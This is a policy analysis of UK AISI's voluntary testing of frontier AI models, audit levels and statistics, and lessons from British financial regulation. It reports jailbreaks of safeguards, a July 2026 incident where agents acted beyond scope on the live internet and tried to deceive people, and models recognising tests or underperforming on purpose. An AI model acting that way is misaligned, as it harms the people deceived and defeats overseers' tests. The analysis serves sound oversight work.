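Even if AISI tested a high percentage of models, that would be only mildly reassuring, because developers and governments have most reason to withhold models that are unusually powerful or sensitive. Mythos 5.1 was a specialist model for cybersecurity and biology, two of the fields in which AISI looks for the gravest dangers, so missing it could matter more than testing ten modest updates.

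On the available evidence, AISI usually gets early access to the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the access is sometimes very good. There is too little public evidence to draw a conclusion about Meta or xAI.

### Did AISI's findings change anything?

There is good evidence that AISI's work has improved safeguards. The October 2025 accounts describe how AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen what users ask Claude and what it replies. The testers disguised forbidden requests in codes and hid instructions in material that the model would read. They found universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and automated the search for better attacks. Anthropic changed the system's design and improved particular filters in response.

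AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Whittaker reports that these findings led OpenAI to change the products, its policy enforcement, and the training of its filters. The best-known repair from the same period followed work by CAISI, the American body, rather than AISI. CAISI found that an attacker could in some conditions take remote control of a ChatGPT Agent session, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

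These accounts come largely from organisations that benefit from describing a successful partnership, but they are still persuasive because the companies admitted specific flaws that their own staff had not removed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the former technology department's annual report in crediting AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release. The number alone does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many of them the developers fixed before launch.

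Evidence that AISI has changed a release is much weaker. None of these accounts describes a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a launch because of AISI's findings. This may mean that developers fixed the worst problems in time, which is how the arrangement should work, or that they act on the findings that are easy to fix and release on schedule regardless. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what AISI thought of each model on the day of its release.

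Voluntary testing works best when a developer wants to find its model's flaws and agrees that they are flaws. It is harder to rely on when a developer accepts AISI's measurements but thinks the remaining risk is worth taking. The public record has no clear example of how such a dispute ended.

### What Parliament and the public can check

Outsiders cannot tell from the results AISI chooses to publish what it did not test or what it told a developer in private. Some secrecy is clearly justified, because a detailed account of an unfixed jailbreak would help anyone who wanted to use it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the name of a model already on sale, the date AISI received it, or the number of serious flaws its developer has since fixed.

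Parliament has struggled to fill the gap. In a letter to de Zoete of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that his request for a meeting with AISI in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The delay may have been only poor administration during Burnham's reorganisation, but MPs have few other ways to check AISI's work.

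The developers have been reluctant too. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Byrne asked for the full text. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that the committee would read the material in confidence, so the reasons against publishing it did not justify withholding it. He gave the company until 11 December.

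White's candour is welcome, and her concern about rivals is serious. If the redacted passages would speed up other developers, publishing them could make the public less safe. Byrne's proposal deals with most of that concern, although the passages become harder to keep secret as more people read them. Either way, Anthropic chose the outside evaluator, decided what the public could read, and may decide whether MPs see the rest.

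### AISI's staff and money

AISI can use its access only if it has people who can test a model in the time available. Its 100 or more technical specialists also study safeguards, develop testing tools and research how to make AI systems follow human intentions, so only some of them will be free when a new model arrives. Launches can also come close together, as in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on a Tuesday and OpenAI released Astra that Thursday. If AISI had received both, its specialists would have had to divide their time or examine one less thoroughly.

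Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the government has recruited well despite paying less than the companies. It may find it harder to keep people. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, spoke at the October hearing as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). A developer will be more willing to give a month of early access to people whose findings its own engineers respect, so losing such people could weaken AISI's access as well as its tests.

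Sunak's government gave £100 million in 2023 to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became AISI. That was start-up money, so it is a poor guide to the institute's annual spending. According to Stan, Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Narayan gave no budget in his October statement. AISI's spending on testing models before release, including the cost of computing, would be more useful for judging the voluntary system than its total budget, because access to models is of limited use if the government can't afford to examine them all.

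### Would a legal duty make developers less open?

The work on safeguards gives supporters of voluntary access a strong argument. AISI found those flaws because engineers gave it unusual access and kept talking to it while fixing them. Parliament could require a developer to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to write a law that made an engineer volunteer which part of the safeguard worried her most.

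It is uncertain how far a legal duty would reduce such candour. Developers benefit when AISI finds a flaw before criminals do, and they would still benefit if the law required them to cooperate. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft might not welcome every version of such a law, but its position makes it harder to assume that legal duties and cooperation are incompatible.

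In their response to the Commons science committee, Labour ministers promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By July 2025 the emphasis had moved to regulators. When the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, she replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

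AISI also depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model, which gives it a reason to be gentle in public when assessing the last one. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding, and its technical reports do include embarrassing results. But it is in much the same position as an auditor whose client could dismiss it at any moment, and such an auditor would have to work hard to convince others of its independence.

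The September case shows that voluntary access can fail without warning, and for the kind of model that AISI most needs to see, but it does not show that a British law would have prevented the failure. If Anthropic was following a request from the American government, a legal duty in Britain would have forced it to choose which government to obey, and it might well have chosen its own. The refusals in the spring of 2024 and the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence for a law, because there is no sign that the American government blocked access. A duty to provide each model a few weeks before release might have been enough in those cases.

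The most promising compromise is a legal minimum with voluntary cooperation above it. The law would guarantee AISI access to the model, basic documentation and enough time to test the model properly. Developers could still offer more, such as their engineers' time or live data from their filters, and AISI could promise not to pass on what it learned from these extras unless it revealed a serious danger. Developers would probably be somewhat less candid, since they would worry about what AISI would count as a serious danger. But a developer could no longer withhold the model merely because its relationship with AISI had soured.

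### Data that would settle the argument

The government could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing a short entry for every frontier release, perhaps three months after launch. Each entry would give the dates when AISI requested the model, when AISI received it, and when the developer released it, along with whether AISI got the version and kind of access it had requested. It would also include how many serious weaknesses AISI reported, how many the developer fixed before launch, and whether AISI tested the fixes. If a developer refused or delayed access, the entry would include the developer's reason.

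Even a dozen such entries would be informative. If they showed that late and refused access was rare, and no more common for the most dangerous models, the case for leaving the system alone would be much stronger. A good average rate of access would offer little reassurance if the missing models were mostly the powerful ones. The most valuable entry would be AISI's own view, on the day of release, of whether the safeguards were adequate. Ministers may resist publishing it, because it could reveal that a developer had ignored a warning and that the government could do nothing about it.

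These entries would not show whether compulsion makes developers less open, since Britain has not tried it. The United States may offer a partial answer, because its government became much more forceful about reviewing models in the summer of 2026 and one could compare what developers gave CAISI before and after. If developers stopped supplying helpful-only versions or took longer to fix the flaws CAISI found, British ministers would have evidence for a fear that so far rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

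## What a model audit can establish

Even if every developer gave AISI every model on time, the government would still have to decide how far to trust the test results. A single successful attempt proves that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to prove that a model cannot do it, or that it will not do it once millions of people are using it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an audit of a frontier developer could work. It proposes giving auditors deep access to confidential information so that they can check the developer's own claims. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain if audits became compulsory, but they are frank about how much auditors cannot yet do.

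### The steps of an audit

Before an auditor assesses whether a new model could give serious help with a cyberattack, the auditor and the developer agree the scope of the audit, which can decide its outcome. A developer usually has many versions of a model, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the public chatbot may reach an accurate conclusion about the company's safest system but leave the riskier ones unassessed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including how well it protects its models from theft, since a thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards the auditor had checked.

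Once the developer has provided access, the auditor tries to find the limits of the model's abilities by giving it hacking tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, with its refusals switched off. If the auditor does this badly, the model will seem less dangerous than it is, and a more patient criminal may find abilities that the audit missed.

The auditor then switches the safeguards back on and tries to get past them. AISI did both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Developers also test their own safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI chose the attacks, and the figures cover only the models' own refusals. An auditor would add attacks the developer had never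 seen and check whether the company's monitoring caught a customer who kept trying.

The auditor might next examine the developer's records and interview its staff to find out whether managers followed the company's release procedure and whether anyone left an unfavourable test result out of the final report. Interviews matter because what people do in the week before a launch may differ from the written policy.

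The auditor then compares the evidence with a threshold. Developers usually set this threshold themselves at present, although the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to set it. The final report should state what the auditor examined, what the developer refused to show, how confident the auditor is and what the developer should fix. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors in a draft but not negotiate the conclusion. If the developer withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may. After the audit, someone has to check that the developer's fixes work.

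### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Auditors with only this access will find just the failures their inputs happen to provoke, and will learn little about the causes. They also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so they may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter.

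White-box access lets an auditor see a model's parameters and its internal activity as it handles a request, and train the model further. By using the model's internal calculations, the auditor can search for inputs that make it fail much more efficiently than by guessing. Researchers first developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models. Further training can also expose abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. By training on a small number of harmful examples, researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training.

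Internal access can occasionally provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but might choose the wrong questions. Finding no detectable trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be stronger evidence that the model did not adjust its answers to them. The researchers acknowledged that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had yet thoroughly analysed a large model.

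Access to company records, which the paper calls outside-the-box access, lets auditors learn things that may leave no clear trace in the model, including the training data, the methods, and the results of internal tests. An auditor who learns that the developer tested the model only in English, for example, knows to try other languages. Records can also show that a developer knew about a weakness and released the model anyway.

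*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires, at minimum, simple querying of the model. Querying shows how the actual system behaves, works on a model of any design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that querying is not enough. Without querying, auditors would mostly examine paperwork, but they need more than querying to check the developer's claims about how it built and protected the model.

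Developers' main worry about deeper access is that their models will leak. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or use a remote connection that lets them run analyses without copying the parameters. Both arrangements cost money and cause delay, but they make secrecy a weak reason to refuse all access to a model's internals.

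### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that a reader can tell a three-week check from a permanent inspection. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
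| 2. Moderate | Several months; some view of the internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence, and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
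| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach the moderate level soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the limited level. In January 2026 they expected the moderate level to be ready by mid-year, but they thought the high level was very difficult at best and the very high level infeasible.

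If a British audit law took effect soon, auditors could therefore be expected to catch honest mistakes and carelessness, but not a developer determined to deceive them. Parliament could partly address this gap by making it an offence to mislead an auditor and by protecting employees who report such deception. Ministers would also have to avoid describing a limited audit as proof that a model was safe.

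### The Zero Energy test

AISI's December 2026 report on two OpenAI models shows how much a test can prove about a dangerous ability. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the range, called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier ranges for models to find, but in Zero Energy it planted none and followed many of the practices experts recommend to companies.

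GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run.

Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence despite the small sample. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below about 78 per cent, the chance of such a result would have been less than one in 20. The time limit also affected the results. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes took 42.6 hours or more, so an auditor who stopped each run after a day would have recorded more failures than successes.

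The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and had nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than it had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. The test did not measure how often they would succeed against a company whose security staff were watching, or whether a criminal could get the public version to attempt an attack. If the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures suggest that the setup error did not make the task easy. AISI could measure how much the error helped by repeating some runs without it, which would be cheap at $168 a run.

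AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability under the company's own framework. Results from Irregular, a private tester, would be harder to match to a threshold. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63 per cent of its easy challenges, 30 per cent of its medium ones, 39 per cent of its hard ones and none of those it labelled "Elite". Irregular's challenges involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, so its results do not contradict AISI's. But GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest exercise every time it finished and never solved Irregular's, so if a law named only one of these tests, the verdict could depend heavily on which one it named. The model also did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones, which suggests that tasks people find harder are not reliably harder for a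 model.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A run of good results is much weaker evidence than a run of successful attacks. Suppose a model fails dangerously with some fixed probability *p* each time someone uses it. An auditor then has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

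With 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses. The table shows how quickly the total cost grows at $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Runs with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Cost at $168 a run |
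|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $504,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $50.4 million |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $504 million |

Short conversations cost far less to test than two-day hacking exercises, and developers can test them on a scale that outsiders rarely match. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with a sample of more than 54,000. Even if a test of that size found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 56 in a million uses. This is one reason for auditors to check a developer's large internal tests as well as run small tests of their own.

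The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use. An auditor learns little more from three hundred slightly different versions of one question than from a few. Criminals look for a request that works and then repeat it, so random tests do not represent what they do. For deliberate misuse, a month's work by a skilled attacker may therefore be more informative than thousands of automatic tests. The formula is better suited to accidents in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues note more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

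### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, AISI discovered model behaviour it had not set out to test. It ran seven models on the ranges 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, some involving attempts to deceive real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. A second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

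AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to test the limits of what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going beyond its intended scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. This is a persuasive criticism of the test, but the conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, since AISI found that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

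Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The conditions were so unusual that this figure should not be read as the rate at which it would misbehave for an ordinary customer. The runs were also not independent. One agent left messages and material online that later agents found and used, which made their own misconduct more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a small fraction of 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, even before allowing for these problems.

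In September AISI reported a study of such behaviour in a simulation, where the agents could not reach real systems. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 29.2 per cent of the simulations. OpenAI's safety overview describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI compares two models and AISI counts failures in situations it designed. AISI's figure would probably surprise a customer who had read only OpenAI's statement, so an auditor's report should present the two together.

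### Models that recognise a test

A simulation is safer than the open internet, but the model may realise that it is in one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Today's models are much more capable, so an auditor should assume that they are at least as good at recognising tests.

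Later that year Anthropic reported that, in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. An auditor who could only query the model would have missed this effect, which is a strong argument for white-box access.

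A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in real use, or may deliberately underperform to avoid extra restrictions. It may also behave worse if it decides that the people it is deceiving are fictional. AISI could not establish how far the agents in July believed they were in an invented scenario, and described the evidence as mixed. Auditors can reduce the problem by building tests from real work and comparing the results with records of what the model did after release, but they cannot yet show that they have removed it.

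### Changes after the audit

An audit applies to one version of a model in one setting. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an AISI range called The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, while the earlier version completed it in three of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least this much almost one time in five by chance. But the newer version also became the first model to solve a simulated industrial control system, so it probably was more capable. An auditor who had reported on the earlier version would have missed this improvement.

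A system can also change when the model does not, for instance if the developer rewrites its standing instructions or sends some customers' requests to a different model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a testing law would have to say whether it covered only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. The agent is much closer to what could cause harm, but there are far more combinations to test.

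Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check more often the things that change more quickly. An auditor might review the company's management once a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happened, and use software to watch continuously for altered settings. The auditor's certificate would list the conditions on which it depended and would lapse if one of them changed materially. Nobody has yet agreed what counts as a material change. If every small update suspended the certificate, developers might delay security repairs to keep it.

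### Who would do the auditing?

Finding suitable auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for them. One moderate-level audit a year for each of a dozen frontier developers, at about $1 million each, would cost about $12 million in total. But the work requires expertise in AI, computer security, biology and company management, and many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company under audit. They would let other specialists contribute if they disclosed their holdings, and let recent employees take on narrow technical tasks. They also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills.

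The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard for auditors to be financially independent. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its income. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten equally large clients to stay within a 10 per cent limit, and there are only about a dozen such developers in the world, enough for one audit firm. Auditors could take on smaller AI companies or other kinds of work, or the limit could be higher. The limit would matter much less if a regulator chose and paid the auditors, which would also remove a conflict of interest that has often weakened company audits.

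Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. Britain is something of an exception because it has AISI, although AISI could not audit every developer with its current staff. Private auditors may decline to audit the riskiest models for fear of a ruinous lawsuit, for example from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

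Auditors also need to run their tests safely. eWeek describes another incident, in which a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. This and AISI's experience in July suggest that any system for accrediting auditors should cover how they contain a model as well as how well they test it. AISI has since promised tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

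### Are the methods too immature for a mandate?

Opponents of compulsory audits can fairly argue that Parliament should not force companies to pay for tests whose meaning experts dispute. Even Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria. A premature rule might also lead the public to trust a certificate that meant very little.

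*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. The report favours the approach of California's frontier AI law, which lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information about those practices. Public bodies then check these disclosures. The resulting evidence can inform stricter rules later, although the report warns that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

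A law could require developers to give AISI each new model a few weeks before release, list the tests they had run, report serious incidents and keep records that an auditor could inspect. These duties are a good answer to the argument that testing methods are too immature to legislate for, because none of them depends on knowing what score makes a model safe. They would also help the methods to mature, since researchers cannot find out whether a test predicts harm if they never see the results for the models that caused it.

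The objection is much stronger against a law that makes release depend on an audit. If the auditor's methods could not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, the regulator would block useful models and approve harmful ones. If the law required only disclosure, the government would still have to persuade developers to change a release, but it could at least warn hospitals and banks, as the National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations in general after Zero Energy.

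### Evidence for a pass-or-fail rule

Parliament would need evidence that a test's results predicted something outside the test before letting it decide whether a developer could release a model. For a cyber test, that evidence could come from comparing scores with later attacks. If criminals got significant help from several models that had passed and hardly any from those that had failed, the test would be measuring the wrong thing. The regulator would need to estimate how often the test wrongly passed models and how often it wrongly failed them, since wrongly failing a model could deprive a hospital of the best tool for repairing its software.

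Separate auditors with the same access should also reach the same verdict nearly every time. The regulator could check this by commissioning two independent audits of each of several models and comparing the results before either auditor sees the other's report. It should also ask a third team to try to overturn each pass with more time, better tools or further training of the model. If a few extra weeks of work often turned a pass into a fail, the pass would mainly reflect the auditor's budget. The verdict should also hold when the auditor disguises the test or suppresses the model's recognition that it is being tested. Finally, the auditor should be able to confirm that customers are getting the version that passed.

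No frontier AI test has met all these conditions, but a rule that applies only when a model fails a test requires less evidence. If a model repeatedly breaks into a hardened network without human help, the regulator can act without knowing how many other dangers the test missed. Parliament could make such a result trigger specific duties, such as stronger protection against theft, checks on who may use the model without its usual safeguards, and a second test with those safeguards on. A model that did not trigger the rule would not be certified as safe, and its developer would remain responsible for any danger the test missed.

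## What financial regulation shows

Frontier AI is too new for anyone to know how well broad principles or compulsory audits would control it, but British finance has long experience of both. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated the industry from 2001 to 2013, relied increasingly on principles before the 2008 banking crisis. Its successors kept the principles and added more compulsory checks. Parliament has required company audits for more than a century, yet auditors approved the accounts of several banks shortly before they collapsed.

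### The Principles for Businesses

The FSA's rulebook began with 11 Principles for Businesses, most of them a sentence long. They required firms to work with skill and care, manage their risks properly, hold enough money, treat customers fairly and be open with the regulator. The FSA could fine a firm for breaching one, but no regulator can fine anyone for breaching the government's five AI principles.

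Detailed rules filled the rest of the rulebook, and in April 2007 the FSA published a paper arguing that it should rely on them less. It believed that long rulebooks encouraged firms to follow the letter of a rule and forget its purpose, and that managers usually knew better than officials how to get a result in their own business. The FSA would therefore set out the outcomes it wanted and let firms decide how to achieve them, according to *Principles matter, FSA says*. It planned to reassess 80 per cent of its rules by the end of 2008. Businesses were enthusiastic, though Compliance Week reported that sceptics thought the benefits might be illusory.

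A few months before the financial crisis began, the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, warned that principles-based regulation would depend on the skill of the FSA's staff, because they would have to make more of the judgements themselves (NAO, 2007). The FSA had set aside an extra £50 million over three years, partly for training.

### How the FSA supervised Northern Rock

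Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It had grown quickly through short-term borrowing from financial markets instead of relying mainly on savers' deposits, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. It therefore had to keep renewing its loans to fund mortgages that lasted for years. When losses on American mortgages alarmed lenders in August 2007, Northern Rock could not renew its borrowing. It sought emergency support from the Bank of England in September, and customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

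The principles already covered this danger, since a bank that could not survive a few weeks without new borrowing was not managing its risks properly. But a supervisor needed to ask what would happen if the markets closed, and keep asking until the bank gave a good answer. About 18 months before the run, an FSA panel instead put Northern Rock on its lightest form of supervision and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

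The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007 and identified four failings (Walsh, 2008). Supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness in its business model as markets changed. Senior FSA staff had not checked the supervisors' work properly. Too few people were supervising the bank directly, and the FSA had not made sure that they used all the information it held about risks. Staff had also not kept records of some key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*.

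Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that the supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard. Langton (2008) reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* that Sants thought it "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. This conclusion was convenient for Sants but also fair, because a diligent supervisor might still have believed the bank when it said that the markets would stay open.

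The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles after reading the review, according to Insurance Age's *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock*. None of the four failings concerned the wording of a principle or the lack of a detailed rule. But a regulator that trusts managers to choose how they comply may gradually stop checking whether they have chosen well.

### The lessons Turner and Sants drew

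Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, published a review of the crisis the following March. He blamed the belief that markets correct themselves. He found that investors had often failed to discipline reckless banks by charging them more to borrow. According to The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes 'The Turner Review'* (2009), he also thought that failing to look at the financial system as a whole had done more damage than failures in supervising individual banks. For example, a supervisor could reasonably approve one bank's plan to sell assets in an emergency without noticing that every other bank had the same plan.

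Sants had already announced a change of approach in a speech a few days before. He called operating on principles alone "illusory" and said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles" (reported in Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*). He also wanted people to be "very frightened of the FSA". He planned to hire 280 extra supervisors and specialists by the end of 2009, a 30 per cent increase in supervisory capacity according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009).

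The remark about people without principles does not explain Northern Rock very well, because the bank's managers seem to have believed in their business model. Honest people can be badly wrong about a risk that has never hurt them. The same could happen in an AI company whose staff sincerely think their safeguards work.

### Black's defence of principles

In *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010), Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, found that the crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but that detailed rules "did not fare much better". She distinguished systems that involve only the regulator and each firm from those that also involve others, such as trade bodies and courts. She also separated formal principles-based regulation, in which the rulebook contains principles, from the substantive kind, in which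 the regulator and firms actually work towards the outcomes behind them. Britain's regulation of Northern Rock was of the formal kind, but the review suggests that it had little of the substantive kind.

Detailed rules can fail too. American accounting rules specified when a company could treat a short-term loan backed by securities as a sale of the securities. Lehman Brothers used these rules to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet just before it reported its results in mid-2008, and took the securities back days later. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, described the technique in 2010. Northern Rock also benefited from detailed rules. In June 2007 the FSA let it calculate its capital under Basel II, a new international standard that treated ordinary mortgages as low-risk. The bank concluded that it had capital to spare and announced a much larger dividend seven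 weeks before the run.

Black's argument is persuasive, but it could excuse almost any failure, since people can nearly always say after a disaster that better supervisors would have prevented it. Principles demand more of supervisors than rules do, so if governments cannot reliably recruit and keep good supervisors, that is a weakness of principles too. Black partly recognised this in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), where she argued that principles can help build trust between regulators and firms but work only if some trust already exists.

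### Payment protection insurance

Banks sold payment protection insurance (PPI) with loans, mortgages and credit cards. It was supposed to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Many customers could never have made a successful claim, for instance because they were self-employed, and some did not know they had bought a policy. By 2011 customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints, according to the FSA.

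The FSA told firms to reconsider complaints using its principles, including the duty to treat customers fairly, as well as its detailed sales rules. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court. It argued that a breach of a principle could not entitle customers to compensation because they had no right to sue over it. It also argued that firms should be able to rely on the detailed rules covering the same sales.

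Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge in the High Court on 20 April 2011, in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). He described the principles as the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA added specific rules. A bank could therefore follow every detailed rule and still owe its customers money. Brown, writing for the motor finance industry, objected that the FSA was applying broad principles retrospectively. That is a serious concern when a firm could not have known what a principle required, but it is hard to believe that a bank needed a specific rule to know that it should not sell insurance to people who could not claim on it.

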